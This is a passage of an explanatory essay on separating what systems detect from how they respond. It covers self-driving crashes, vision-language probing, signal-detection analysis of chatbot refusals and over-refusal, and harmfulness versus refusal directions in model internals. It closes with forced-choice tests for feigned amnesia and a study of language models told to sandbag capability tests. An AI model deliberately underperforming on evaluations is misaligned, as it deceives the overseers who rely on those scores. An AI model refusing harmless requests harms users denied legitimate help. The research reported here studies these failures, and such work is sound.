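From 5.6 seconds before impact, the car represented an object, because its record of Herzberg's position fed into its plans and could be wrong. For the last 1.2 seconds, it also represented that object as a bicycle and, correctly, as being on a collision course. It never represented a pedestrian, because the software could have classified her as one and never did. It is less clear whether the car represented danger. Uber defined an emergency only by how hard the car would have to brake, so a steel post in the lane would have put the software into the same state.

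### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped beside a school bus that was letting students off. It then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation, adds that the car first turned right to avoid the corner of the bus. The car had clearly sensed the bus, but its behavior doesn't show whether the software had classified it as a school bus, had registered the flashing lights, or had done both and driven on anyway.

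*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, attributes the problem to prediction and planning. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. The updated software prioritizes staying stopped while the bus's red lights flash or its stop arm is out. On this account, a car could represent the bus and its signals correctly and still pass it, because the car wrongly represented the bus as waiting for the car to move.

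The filing covers 12 traffic citations from September to November 2025, but it may not explain every incident. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. Waymo did not finish installing the new software until November 17, so the cars in some of those five cases may still have had the old version. Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and the August release cannot have caused any earlier ones.

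An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026 had a different immediate cause. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence as preliminary and does not yet name a probable cause. The question suggests that the software had not determined whether the signals were active, unless Waymo's cars routinely send such questions for confirmation. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes Waymo as saying it had collected data with the district on the buses' light patterns. That would make sense if the cars had trouble classifying the lights, though Waymo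 didn't say so.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished the update. The regulator opened a new investigation covering 2,895 vehicles on November 6, 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). These documents attribute the fall 2025 citations to planning and show a remote employee's error in one later case. They do not establish what caused the other incidents after the update, and none of them attributes an incident to a failure to sense the bus.

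### Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model has a visual encoder, which turns an image into numerical features, and a language model, which uses those features to answer questions. A wrong answer may mean that the encoder lost the relevant information or that the language model failed to use it.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of vision-language models with direct readouts from the models' visual encoders on six visual tasks, including judging depth and matching points between images. In the matching task, the model sees a marked reference point and has to say which of four other points corresponds to it, so guessing is right 25% of the time. A direct readout can skip the language model by comparing the encoder's features at the reference point with those at each candidate. Across the tasks, the full models did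 substantially worse than their own encoders and fell to near chance.

Fu and colleagues then checked whether the information was lost inside the full model. Readouts from every layer were about as accurate as readouts from the encoder, so the information had not degraded. Adjusting the prompt helped only a little. The models' answers also resembled the ones they gave without an image, which suggests a bias toward certain answer letters. Fu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual features.

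Language models sometimes make good use of visual information. Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied three models with a common type of encoder and found that the language model can make up for some weaknesses in the features it receives. Changing the input can also help models use information they would otherwise ignore. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, masked images so that the relevant regions stood out, which raised the accuracy of several families of models without retraining.

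Tests on road scenes show a similar gap between recognizing objects and judging danger. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), the models answered 78–89% of questions about visible objects and road context correctly, but two of them, Moondream and PaliGemma, scored only 34.0% and 38.1% on questions about hazards. These scores alone can't show that the models failed to detect the hazards. If 66% of the scenes contained a hazard, a model that always answered "no hazard" would score 34%, regardless of what its encoder had detected. When the researchers grouped the responses by correct answer, they found that the models had very different decision policies, so part of the gap may come from how readily each model reports a hazard.

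*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) examines the models' internal activity to separate the two kinds of error, which it calls perceptual and cognitive failures. In a perceptual failure, the visual information needed for an answer does not reach the model's last layer. In a cognitive failure, the information is well encoded but the answer is still wrong. The study found both, and also found that visual concepts quickly became harder to read from the models' internal activity as objects got farther away. A model may therefore detect a nearby pedestrian without acting on that information, but fail to detect a distant one.

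*Commit2Drive* (2026) measured how often two components of a driving model called ORION disagreed about hazards. The perception component reports what is on the road, and the language component answers questions in words. A hazard was a vehicle, pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that would reach the front of the car within three seconds if it kept its current velocity. The components disagreed on 12.9% of the scored frames. The language component was wrong in 84% of those disagreements, so the perception component was right and the language component was wrong on about 11% of the scored frames.

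### A model that plans a path through the obstacle

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to distinguish hazards a model misses from hazards it detects but does not act on. Cercola, Luo and colleagues studied Alpamayo-1.5, a model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and then plans a path. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the lane. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the planned paths went into it.

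Researchers tested whether the model had registered the obstacle by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. The probe distinguished obstacle scenes from empty ones with an AUC of 0.998. Given one random scene of each kind, it would pick the obstacle scene 99.8% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 4.1. Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 meters away, the model planned paths that hit it.

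Removing the record of the car's own motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In another test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 meters ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of along it. The share of the model's written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 meters.

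The model might still have been unable to plan a safe stop. To test this, the researchers left the model's training unchanged and added a term to the path generator that pushed paths away from the obstacle. With the obstacle's exact position, the term cut the share of paths that hit it from 58.1% to 14.5%. At a new set of sites, the researchers estimated the position from the model's internal activity, and the share fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. The model therefore had precise enough information about the obstacle's position to brake for it, and it could plan the braking.

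The failure also appeared when the model could keep replanning as it drove. In 24 scenes where it had to brake for a vehicle stopped ahead, it slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the vehicle in 13. So the obstacle influenced its driving somewhat, but far too little.

A probe alone cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The written reasoning shows that this model did use information about the stopped vehicle to decide what to write, though it seems to have largely ignored the vehicle when choosing how to drive. In Tempe, by contrast, the software had no correct prediction to act on until 1.2 seconds before the crash.

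### Separating the explanations without a log

An outside tester could have learned a good deal about Uber's car by running it on a closed track, with a dummy in place of Herzberg, and changing one feature of the scene at a time. The table shows what each explanation of the crash predicts if that explanation is complete.

| Change to the scene | The sensors missed her in the dark | The software mispredicted her path | The software withheld the brakes |
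|---|---|---|---|
| Same crossing in daylight | Brakes in time | No change | No change |
| Same crossing at a marked crosswalk | No change | Brakes in time | No change |
| In daylight, a car ahead brakes hard | Brakes at once | Brakes at once | Brakes after a delay |

The crosswalk matters because Uber's software assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near one. After the crash, Volvo ran a related test in simulation on its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Running the same variations on Uber's software could have shown how much its response depended on the pedestrian's path.

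These tests would still not always show what had failed. If the car braked at the crosswalk and nowhere else, the software might have failed to classify the dummy as a pedestrian elsewhere, or might have classified it correctly but predicted that it would wait. A failure at a later stage of processing can also hide an earlier one. Uber's software held back hard braking in every emergency, so if a dummy had appeared at the last moment, the delay would have been the same however well the software had classified it. With a Waymo car, a tester at the roadside could not tell whether the software or someone in Michigan had misread the bus.

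The choice of scenes also affects the collision rate. Cercola and colleagues found that on recordings of ordinary driving, only 2.5% of Alpamayo's planned paths ran into a stationary object, mainly because the objects were parked at the curb and the car did not need to brake. Recordings of human driving rarely show a moving car that must brake for something stationary in its lane, because people usually avoid getting that close.

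One way to test an image model is to edit a picture so that the correct answer reverses. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) did this with well-known visual illusions and found that many models kept their original answer. The edited feature evidently did not control the answer. The possible causes listed in the study include low image resolution, which would mean that the model never received the detail, and reliance on learned language patterns, which could lead it to ignore a detail it had.

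A second kind of response can help here, as forced choice did with blindsight. Alpamayo's written reasoning shows that it had registered the vehicle across its lane, although its planned paths alone would suggest that it barely had. A second response that shows no sign of the hazard is less informative. When the same vehicle stood along the lane, only a tenth of the written reasoning called for a stop, although the car could not have driven through it then either.

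Correct answers can hide internal differences too. Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026), in *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, had three families of models choose between a true caption and a false one, and kept only the cases where the model chose correctly whichever caption came first. The false captions still shifted the models' internal state just before the answer more than a harmless rewording did. The researchers don't treat this as a sign that the models were about to fail. Two models with identical scores on such a test could still differ in how much a false caption shifts their internal state.

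## Language models that refuse dangerous requests

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with things like fraud, malware or weapons. A refusal alone doesn't show that the chatbot recognized the danger, because a program that replied "Sorry, I can't help with that" to every message would refuse every harmful request without processing its content.

Many safety tests cannot detect such a program because they contain only harmful requests. They also need harmless requests, just as the roadside alarm needed safe scenes. Refusing a harmful request then counts as a hit and refusing a harmless one as a false alarm, and the two rates give d′ and c. Refusal is the positive response, so a high c means a bias against refusing.

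In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then in an altered text format. The table shows the refusal rates of two of the models and the d′ and c values calculated from them.

| Model and format | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
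| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 92% | 10% | 2.69 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, altered | 99% | 99% | 0.00 | −2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain | 92% | 11% | 2.63 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, altered | 91% | 30% | 1.87 | −0.41 |

On the altered text, a test with only harmful requests would rank Llama above Qwen, even though Llama's refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful (a d′ of zero). Refusing all requests in this format may still be a sensible policy, since few ordinary users write that way, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on it. The d′ of zero also does not show that Llama could not tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It may have recognized the harmful ones and refused everything in that format anyway.

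### What system prompts change

A system prompt is text that a company places before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. If a company adds "prioritize safety" and the model then refuses more harmful requests, it may have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just refuse more readily. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) separated these possibilities in 13 models.

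One study used eight kinds of system prompt, each with a different priority. For example, "answer" prompts favored direct answers, "refuse" prompts favored declining, and "clarify" prompts favored asking what the user meant. Each kind had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones stated when to apply it, and the clearest also stated what to do in uncertain cases. With three wordings for each combination, this made 72 prompts. The study tested ten open models on 850 requests under each prompt, 600 unsafe and 250 safe.

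The next table gives each factor's partial η², the share of the variation that the factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Kind of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The kind of prompt therefore affected how readily models refused much more than how well their refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. The average c was 0.553 under "answer" prompts and 0.302 under "refuse" prompts, and it was lower under "refuse" prompts for all 13 models. With this shift, a model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average in the study, would refuse 81% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe requests instead of 4%. Models also refused more readily when prompts were clearer. From the vaguest prompts to the clearest,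 c fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41.

The kind of prompt had some effect on sensitivity. The average d′ was 2.46 under "answer" prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. But most of the other differences were not significant, and their direction varied between models.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on just 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models received were unsafe, so one unsafe request could change a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini had the highest d′ in the study, at 4.08, but this is weak evidence that it discriminates better than Gemma-4-31B, whose d′ of 3.02 comes from the full set of requests. The main result holds without the frontier models, with the kind of prompt having a partial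 η² of 0.063 for sensitivity and 0.360 for the criterion.

A bigger difficulty is that a model can respond to danger without refusing, by asking what the user intends or offering a safe alternative. The analysis counts both as failures to refuse. Suppose a model recognizes 90 of 100 harmful requests, refuses 60 of them and offers a safe alternative to the other 30. If it also refuses 5 of 100 harmless requests, its refusals give a d′ of 1.90. Counting safe alternatives as positive responses too would raise d′ to 2.93, provided the model offered none in reply to harmless requests. Refusals and safe alternatives are also hard to tell apart. A language model classified the responses, and a person who checked 105 of them agreed with it on only 72. Most of the disagreements involved safe alternatives.

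Gupta and Tanwisuth say that their analysis does not directly measure a model's ability to recognize harmful requests. The criterion also needs caution, because a "refuse" prompt might make every request look more dangerous to the model instead of making it readier to refuse. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* that even input without content can make a model refuse more or less readily, depending on the model.

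### Models that predict their own refusals

Another way to learn about a model's judgment is to ask it in advance whether it will refuse a request. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, did this with four models and 300 requests, each in three wordings. The requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then responded to the same request in a fresh conversation with no record of the prediction.

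In this study, a hit is a predicted refusal that the model then makes, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal followed by an answer. So d′ measures how well the predictions separate the requests the model refuses from those it answers, whether or not the requests are harmful.

| Model | d′ | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
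| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama had the second-highest sensitivity but the lowest accuracy, because it predicted refusal too often. Its predictions were correct for 98.9% of the requests it almost always refused, but for only 68.7% of those it almost always answered.

All four models did worse on requests they refused in some wordings and answered in others. GPT-5.2's d′ was 1.78 for requests it almost always answered and 0.51 for those it usually answered. Some decline is unavoidable because responses that vary can't be predicted reliably.

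Gondil suggests that safety training gives models representations of harmfulness that they can partly consult. However, a person who knows nothing about a chatbot's internal states can also predict that it will explain how to bake a cake and refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A useful comparison would be to have a second model predict the first model's refusals. If it did as well as the first model, the first model's predictions would show that it can judge requests and knows how chatbots usually behave, but not that it has special access to its own states.

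The errors may be better evidence of whether a model recognizes harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and an answer only 3 times. Its errors were most common for requests that Gondil had labeled "likely harmful", where 20.7% of its predictions were wrong, compared with 9.0% for "borderline" requests. Gondil's explanation is that models recognize these requests as harmful but need more evidence to refuse than they predict. If so, a model can recognize harm and answer anyway, and comparing its prediction with its actual response can reveal this without measuring its internal activity. But a model that overestimated its own caution would make the same errors.

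These results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil's main analysis treats partial refusals as refusals, meaning cases where a model declines one part of a request and helps with another. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Researchers can examine recognition more directly when they can read a model's internal activity. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an internal state at each one. The chat software adds a few fixed tokens to the prompt after the user's instruction.

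Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's internal state at the last token of the instruction with its state at the last token of the whole prompt. They first averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it accepted. Harmfulness and refusal go together in both groups, so these averages alone could not show which of the two the states reflected. The researchers therefore checked which average the states were closer to when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

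| Request | End of the instruction | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused it | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The model's internal states at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. This suggests that the model can hold correct information about harmfulness at one point in the prompt and still give the wrong kind of response.

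In the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues raise the counterargument that the state at the end of the prompt might also represent harmfulness, but wrongly. The model would then refuse a harmless request because, by the end of the prompt, it has come to judge the request harmful. This would produce the same grouping, so the researchers needed to change the states and see what happened.

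They did this by steering, which means adding activity along a chosen direction to the model's internal state. They calculated the harmfulness direction by subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, both measured at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction runs from accepted prompts to refused ones. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

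Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so a refusal could not show whether the steering had made the request seem harmful or had only made the model refuse.

### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues separated these two effects by changing the question so that recognizing harm called for an agreeable answer. They replaced a request for help making a cake with a prompt that says a user wants to make one and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The answer should change to "Certainly" if steering makes the cake seem harmful, but it should be "No" if steering only makes the model produce refusing words.

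| User's request | Answer without steering | After steering along the harmfulness direction | After steering toward refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (steered toward harmful) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (steered toward harmless) | "No" |

The cake example shows that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment. It is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because the answer was already "No" and would have stayed "No" if the steering had done nothing. The bomb example is more informative about the refusal direction. If that direction had made requests seem more harmful to the model, the answer should have stayed "Certainly", but it changed to "No".

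The harmfulness direction also does more than promote one kind of word, since it leads to refusals in ordinary requests and to "Certainly" in the inverted question. Both responses suit a harmful request but have little else in common. The state at the end of the instruction is therefore a good candidate for a representation of harmfulness. It carries information about whether a request is harmful, it affects the model's responses, and it can be wrong, as when steering makes a cake seem dangerous.

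It is less clear what the refusal direction represents. A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. The direction may therefore only make the model produce words of refusal. Zhao and colleagues partly conceded this, replying that the name describes what the direction does, that its effect may be shallow, and that it would be worth studying whether models have any concept of declining to answer. They also said that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the steered model sometimes declines and sometimes gives an answer similar to "No".

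This objection weakens the claim that a separate state represents a decision to refuse, because the model may just tend to begin its reply with words like "Sorry". The objection doesn't affect the evidence about harmfulness, which comes from the other direction.

### Detecting harm in requests that the model answered

Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness signal into a classifier called Latent Guard, which labels a request by whether the model's internal state is closer to its states for harmful or harmless requests. They report that on one group of harmful requests that Qwen2 had answered, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, while Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, was right 17.8% of the time. Qwen2's behavior gave no sign that it had registered any harm in these requests, but Latent Guard detected harm in most of them from Qwen2's internal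 state.

That figure is only a hit rate, because every request in the group was harmful. But Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard was also particularly good at recognizing harmless requests that models had wrongly refused. A classifier that labeled everything harmful would get all of those wrong. They also found that the harmfulness signal barely changed in models that were further trained to accept harmful requests.

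As with the probe of Alpamayo, the classifier's accuracy alone does not show that the model used the information. The reply-inversion test makes it more plausible that the model did, because it shows that changes in the same kind of signal affect the model's answers.

### Later evidence on the separation

Other researchers have since found a similar separation. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers across five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, they differed most in the late layers.

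Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, adapted the reply-inversion test to three models, one each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They found a harm direction for each of 11 categories, such as fraud or privacy violation, and removed the part it shared with a general harm direction. They then steered harmless requests along what remained. In Qwen, the remaining direction for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points and produced refusals in 1.0% of cases. The remaining direction for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by 5.1 points and produced refusals in 7.1% of cases. So a change can have a large effect on the harm judgment and almost none on refusal.

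Still, categories that affected the harm judgment more also tended to produce more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.94 in Gemma, 0.81 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. Steering along the category directions also usually moved the models' later layers toward the general harm direction, even though these were at right angles to it in the steered layer. The low cosine similarity that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2 does not show that harmfulness and refusal work independently, because a signal at right angles to another in one layer can still contribute to it in a later one.

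*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) studied how training affects the two signals. It compared 18 base models, which are trained to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Each layer of these models has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add to the model's internal state.

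The researchers trained probes to tell from these updates whether a request was harmful. To measure support for refusal, they converted the internal state into a score z for every word in the vocabulary and calculated

R = log Σ exp(z of refusing words) − log Σ exp(z of complying words).

An update that raises R makes a refusal more likely. The researchers measured how much more each update raised R for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

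Harmfulness was already readable in the base models, and further training did not systematically make it more readable. But in all 18 pairs, the trained model's MLPs raised R more selectively for harmful requests than the base model's MLPs did. The ratio of the MLPs' effect on refusing words to their effect on 16 other sets of words rose from 1.10 to 4.20, so training had not simply made their updates larger.

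Six of the models can write out their reasoning before they answer. The request's harmfulness stayed readable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs added little support for refusal until just before the answer began. An observer who measured only support for refusal halfway through the reasoning would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the request as harmful.

Weng and colleagues also qualify the idea that models refuse some requests they internally judge harmless. They compared harmless but risky-sounding requests that a model refused with those it answered. The refused ones had stronger harmfulness signals on average, though still weaker than those of typical harmful requests. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' findings. If the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, a wrongly refused request at 0.3 is closer to the harmless average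 but still above it. Some wrongful refusals may therefore be ordinary false alarms, caused by harmless requests that give more evidence of harm than most.

Models answered harmful requests after different kinds of internal failure. In some cases the signals for harmfulness and refusal were both weak, while in others the harmfulness signal was stronger but the refusal signal was still weak. An outside observer would see a harmful answer either way, even though the model had partly missed the danger in the first case and detected more of it in the second.

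The two measures were also more useful together than separately. Weng and colleagues used them to decide whether to add a reminder to a request before the model answered, and whether the reminder should stress safety, helpfulness or both. They tested this mostly on requests that the models had previously handled wrongly. The average of three error rates was 61.6% without reminders, 38.1% when they used only the harmfulness measure, 35.0% with only the refusal measure and 30.3% with both. The improvement from combining them suggests that the two measures carry partly different information.

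Refusal may also fail at another stage. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that two small models can compute refusal internally without expressing it in the response.

### Recognition that refusals do not reveal

The d′ that Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated measures how well a model discriminates between harmful and harmless requests in its refusals. It can be lower than the discrimination inside the model, even if nothing interferes with recognition. Suppose a model's internal evidence separates harmful from harmless requests with a d′ of 3, both for questions about chemistry and for questions about computer security. For chemistry, its cutoff is at 1.5, halfway between the two averages, so it refuses 93.3% of harmful requests and 6.7% of harmless ones. For security, its cutoff is at 3, so it refuses 50% and 0.1%. In a test with equal numbers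 of both, the rates are

H = (93.3% + 50%)/2 = 71.7% and F = (6.7% + 0.1%)/2 = 3.4%.

These give a d′ of 2.40, although the model's evidence has a d′ of 3 for each topic. A cutoff that changes from case to case lowers the measured d′, as with G.Y.'s shifting criterion. If a system prompt made a model use the same cutoff for every topic, the measured d′ would rise even if the model recognized dangerous requests no better than before.

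Among the ten open models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on the full set of requests, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. A model with a low d′ may be poor at recognizing harm, or it may recognize harm well but often fail to refuse. Weng and colleagues found that training can strengthen the link between harmfulness and refusal without making harmfulness more readable inside the model. That change alone could raise the d′ of refusals.

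Researchers who cannot see inside a model can test for the second possibility by asking the reply-inversion question without steering. If a model answers a harmful request and also says "Certainly" when asked whether the request could cause harm, it has information about the harm that its first response did not reveal. Researchers would also need to ask about harmless requests. Because the question is a yes/no test, a model that says "No" may have registered some danger, but not enough to call the request harmful.

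## Knowledge that shows only in multiple-choice tests

A test that makes the subject pick one of several answers can reveal information that a yes/no question misses, as happened with blindsight. Forensic psychologists use such tests on people who say they remember nothing about a crime. Researchers have recently given similar tests to language models, both to catch models that score badly on purpose and to find out what models know but fail to say.

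### Scoring worse than a guess

*Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) reports that about 20 to 30% of violent offenders claim to have forgotten their crime. Some may really have forgotten, for example after drinking heavily, but the claim can also help a defendant. To test it, a psychologist writes questions about details that only the offender and the police should know. Each question has one right answer and one equally plausible wrong answer, and the suspect must choose.

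Someone with no memory of the crime has to guess and should get about half the answers right. Someone who remembers it and wants to seem ignorant may pick wrong answers on purpose. If they do this often enough, their score will be lower than guessing can plausibly explain. They must have information about which answers are right to avoid them so reliably.

With 50 questions, the probability that a guesser gets s or fewer right is

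P(X ≤ s) = [C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, s)] / 2⁵⁰,

where C(50, i) is the number of ways to choose which i answers are right. For s = 18 this comes to about 0.03. A guesser averages 25 right answers with a standard deviation of √(50 × ½ × ½) = 3.5, so 18 is two standard deviations below the average. For s = 15 the probability is only 0.003. *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* describes a patient who scored 26, 15 and 23 out of 50 in three rounds of a picture-memory test. If she had guessed throughout, the chance of at least one score as low as 15 would have been about 1%.

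The calculation assumes that an ignorant person finds both answers equally attractive. In a Dutch case that Jelicic describes, a man named Randy said he had no memory of stabbing his girlfriend to death. Ten forensic psychologists checked 25 questions about the crime, and five were dropped because one answer was more plausible than the other. Randy got 6 of the remaining 20 right, and 5.8% of guessers would score 6 or lower. But if the wrong answers had been slightly more attractive, so that guessers chose the right one only 40% of the time, a quarter of them would have scored that low.

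Jelicic concludes that there was a less than 6% chance that Randy's amnesia was genuine. That confuses two probabilities, because 5.8% is the chance of such a low score if he was guessing. The chance that he was guessing, given his score, also depends on how common genuine amnesia is and how often feigners score that low. If half of feigners score that low and half of the defendants who claim amnesia really have it, 10% of the defendants with such low scores will have genuine amnesia. If nine in ten really have it instead, 51% will. Other evidence also counted against Randy, including a high score on a questionnaire that detects feigned symptoms, and the court did not believe him.

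### How many feigners score below chance

When researchers tell volunteers to feign memory loss or a sensory deficit, 40% to 60% score below chance, while about 95% of genuine performers do not. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the earlier studies that produced these figures. For example, 59% of feigners scored below chance in *Symptom validity testing of feigned amnesia for a mock crime* (2004), as did 40% of the 20 students in *Symptom validity testing of feigned dissociative disorder*, who answered only 15 questions.

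Short tests miss more feigners than long ones. Suppose a feigner picks the wrong answer 65% of the time, and the psychologist flags a score if fewer than 5% of guessers would score that low. With 20 questions, the cutoff is 5 right answers, and the feigner has a 25% chance of being flagged. With 50 questions, the cutoff is 18 and the chance is 62%.

Rates among real patients are lower. Loring, Larrabee and colleagues (2006), in *Victoria Symptom Validity Test Performance in a Heterogenous Clinical Sample*, reviewed results from a test in which patients saw a five-digit number and, a few seconds later, chose it from a pair. On the 24 harder items, about 3% of guessers would get 7 or fewer right. Of 25 patients who came through lawyers, workers' compensation or disability insurers, 5 scored that low. Only 1 of 346 patients referred by doctors did, and that patient may have been an unlucky guesser.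 Another 37 of the doctors' patients scored between 8 and 15, the range for guessing, and among about 40 guessers, one would typically score 7 or below. Luck is a poor explanation for the 5 low scores in the group of 25, because 15 of that group scored well above chance and so were probably not guessing.

Published criminal cases can make the test seem to catch nearly everyone, because psychologists are probably more likely to publish a striking result than an ambiguous one. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* (Zago, Piacquadio and colleagues, 2019) reports that a man charged with murdering his wife recognized only 3 of 20 words he had just studied. Someone guessing would score that low about once in 800 attempts. The paper also describes three homicide defendants who scored below chance.

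A score near chance doesn't rule out feigning, because people who feign can also score near chance. In the studies that Orthey and colleagues summarize, 45–50% of feigners said they had deliberately mixed right and wrong answers. Suppose a psychologist tests 100 feigners and 100 people with genuine amnesia, and the test flags 50 of the feigners and 5 of the others. Then 91% of the people it flags are feigning, but so are 34% of those it doesn't flag.

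Orthey and colleagues studied 73 volunteers who feigned red-green blindness and said they had mixed right and wrong answers. In the standard version of the test, the number of right answers did not distinguish them from simulated guessers. The order of the answers was more informative, because people who try to look random switch between right and wrong too often. Given one feigner and one simulated guesser, answer order would identify the feigner 69% of the time.

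Testers can also give several tests. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) found that, among 1,032 people with alleged injuries or chronic pain, several tests were more likely than one to produce a below-chance score. But guessers would also be more likely to score below chance at least once if they took several tests. With three independent tests and a 3% false-alarm rate on each, about 9% of guessers would do so.

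### Language models told to do badly

Developers and governments test AI models for dangerous capabilities. A model could seem safer than it is by deliberately doing badly on these tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Below-chance scores might reveal this, as they can reveal that a person is faking memory loss.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (April 2026) looked for below-chance scores in three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics), first normally and then with an instruction to underperform. The questions had ten options, so random guessing would get about 10% right. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that level, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

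The models failed to show the effect for different reasons. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to do badly and gave the same answers as before on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama's scores dropped in every subject, but it had shifted toward certain answer positions, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%, wherever the right answer was. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points after the instruction.

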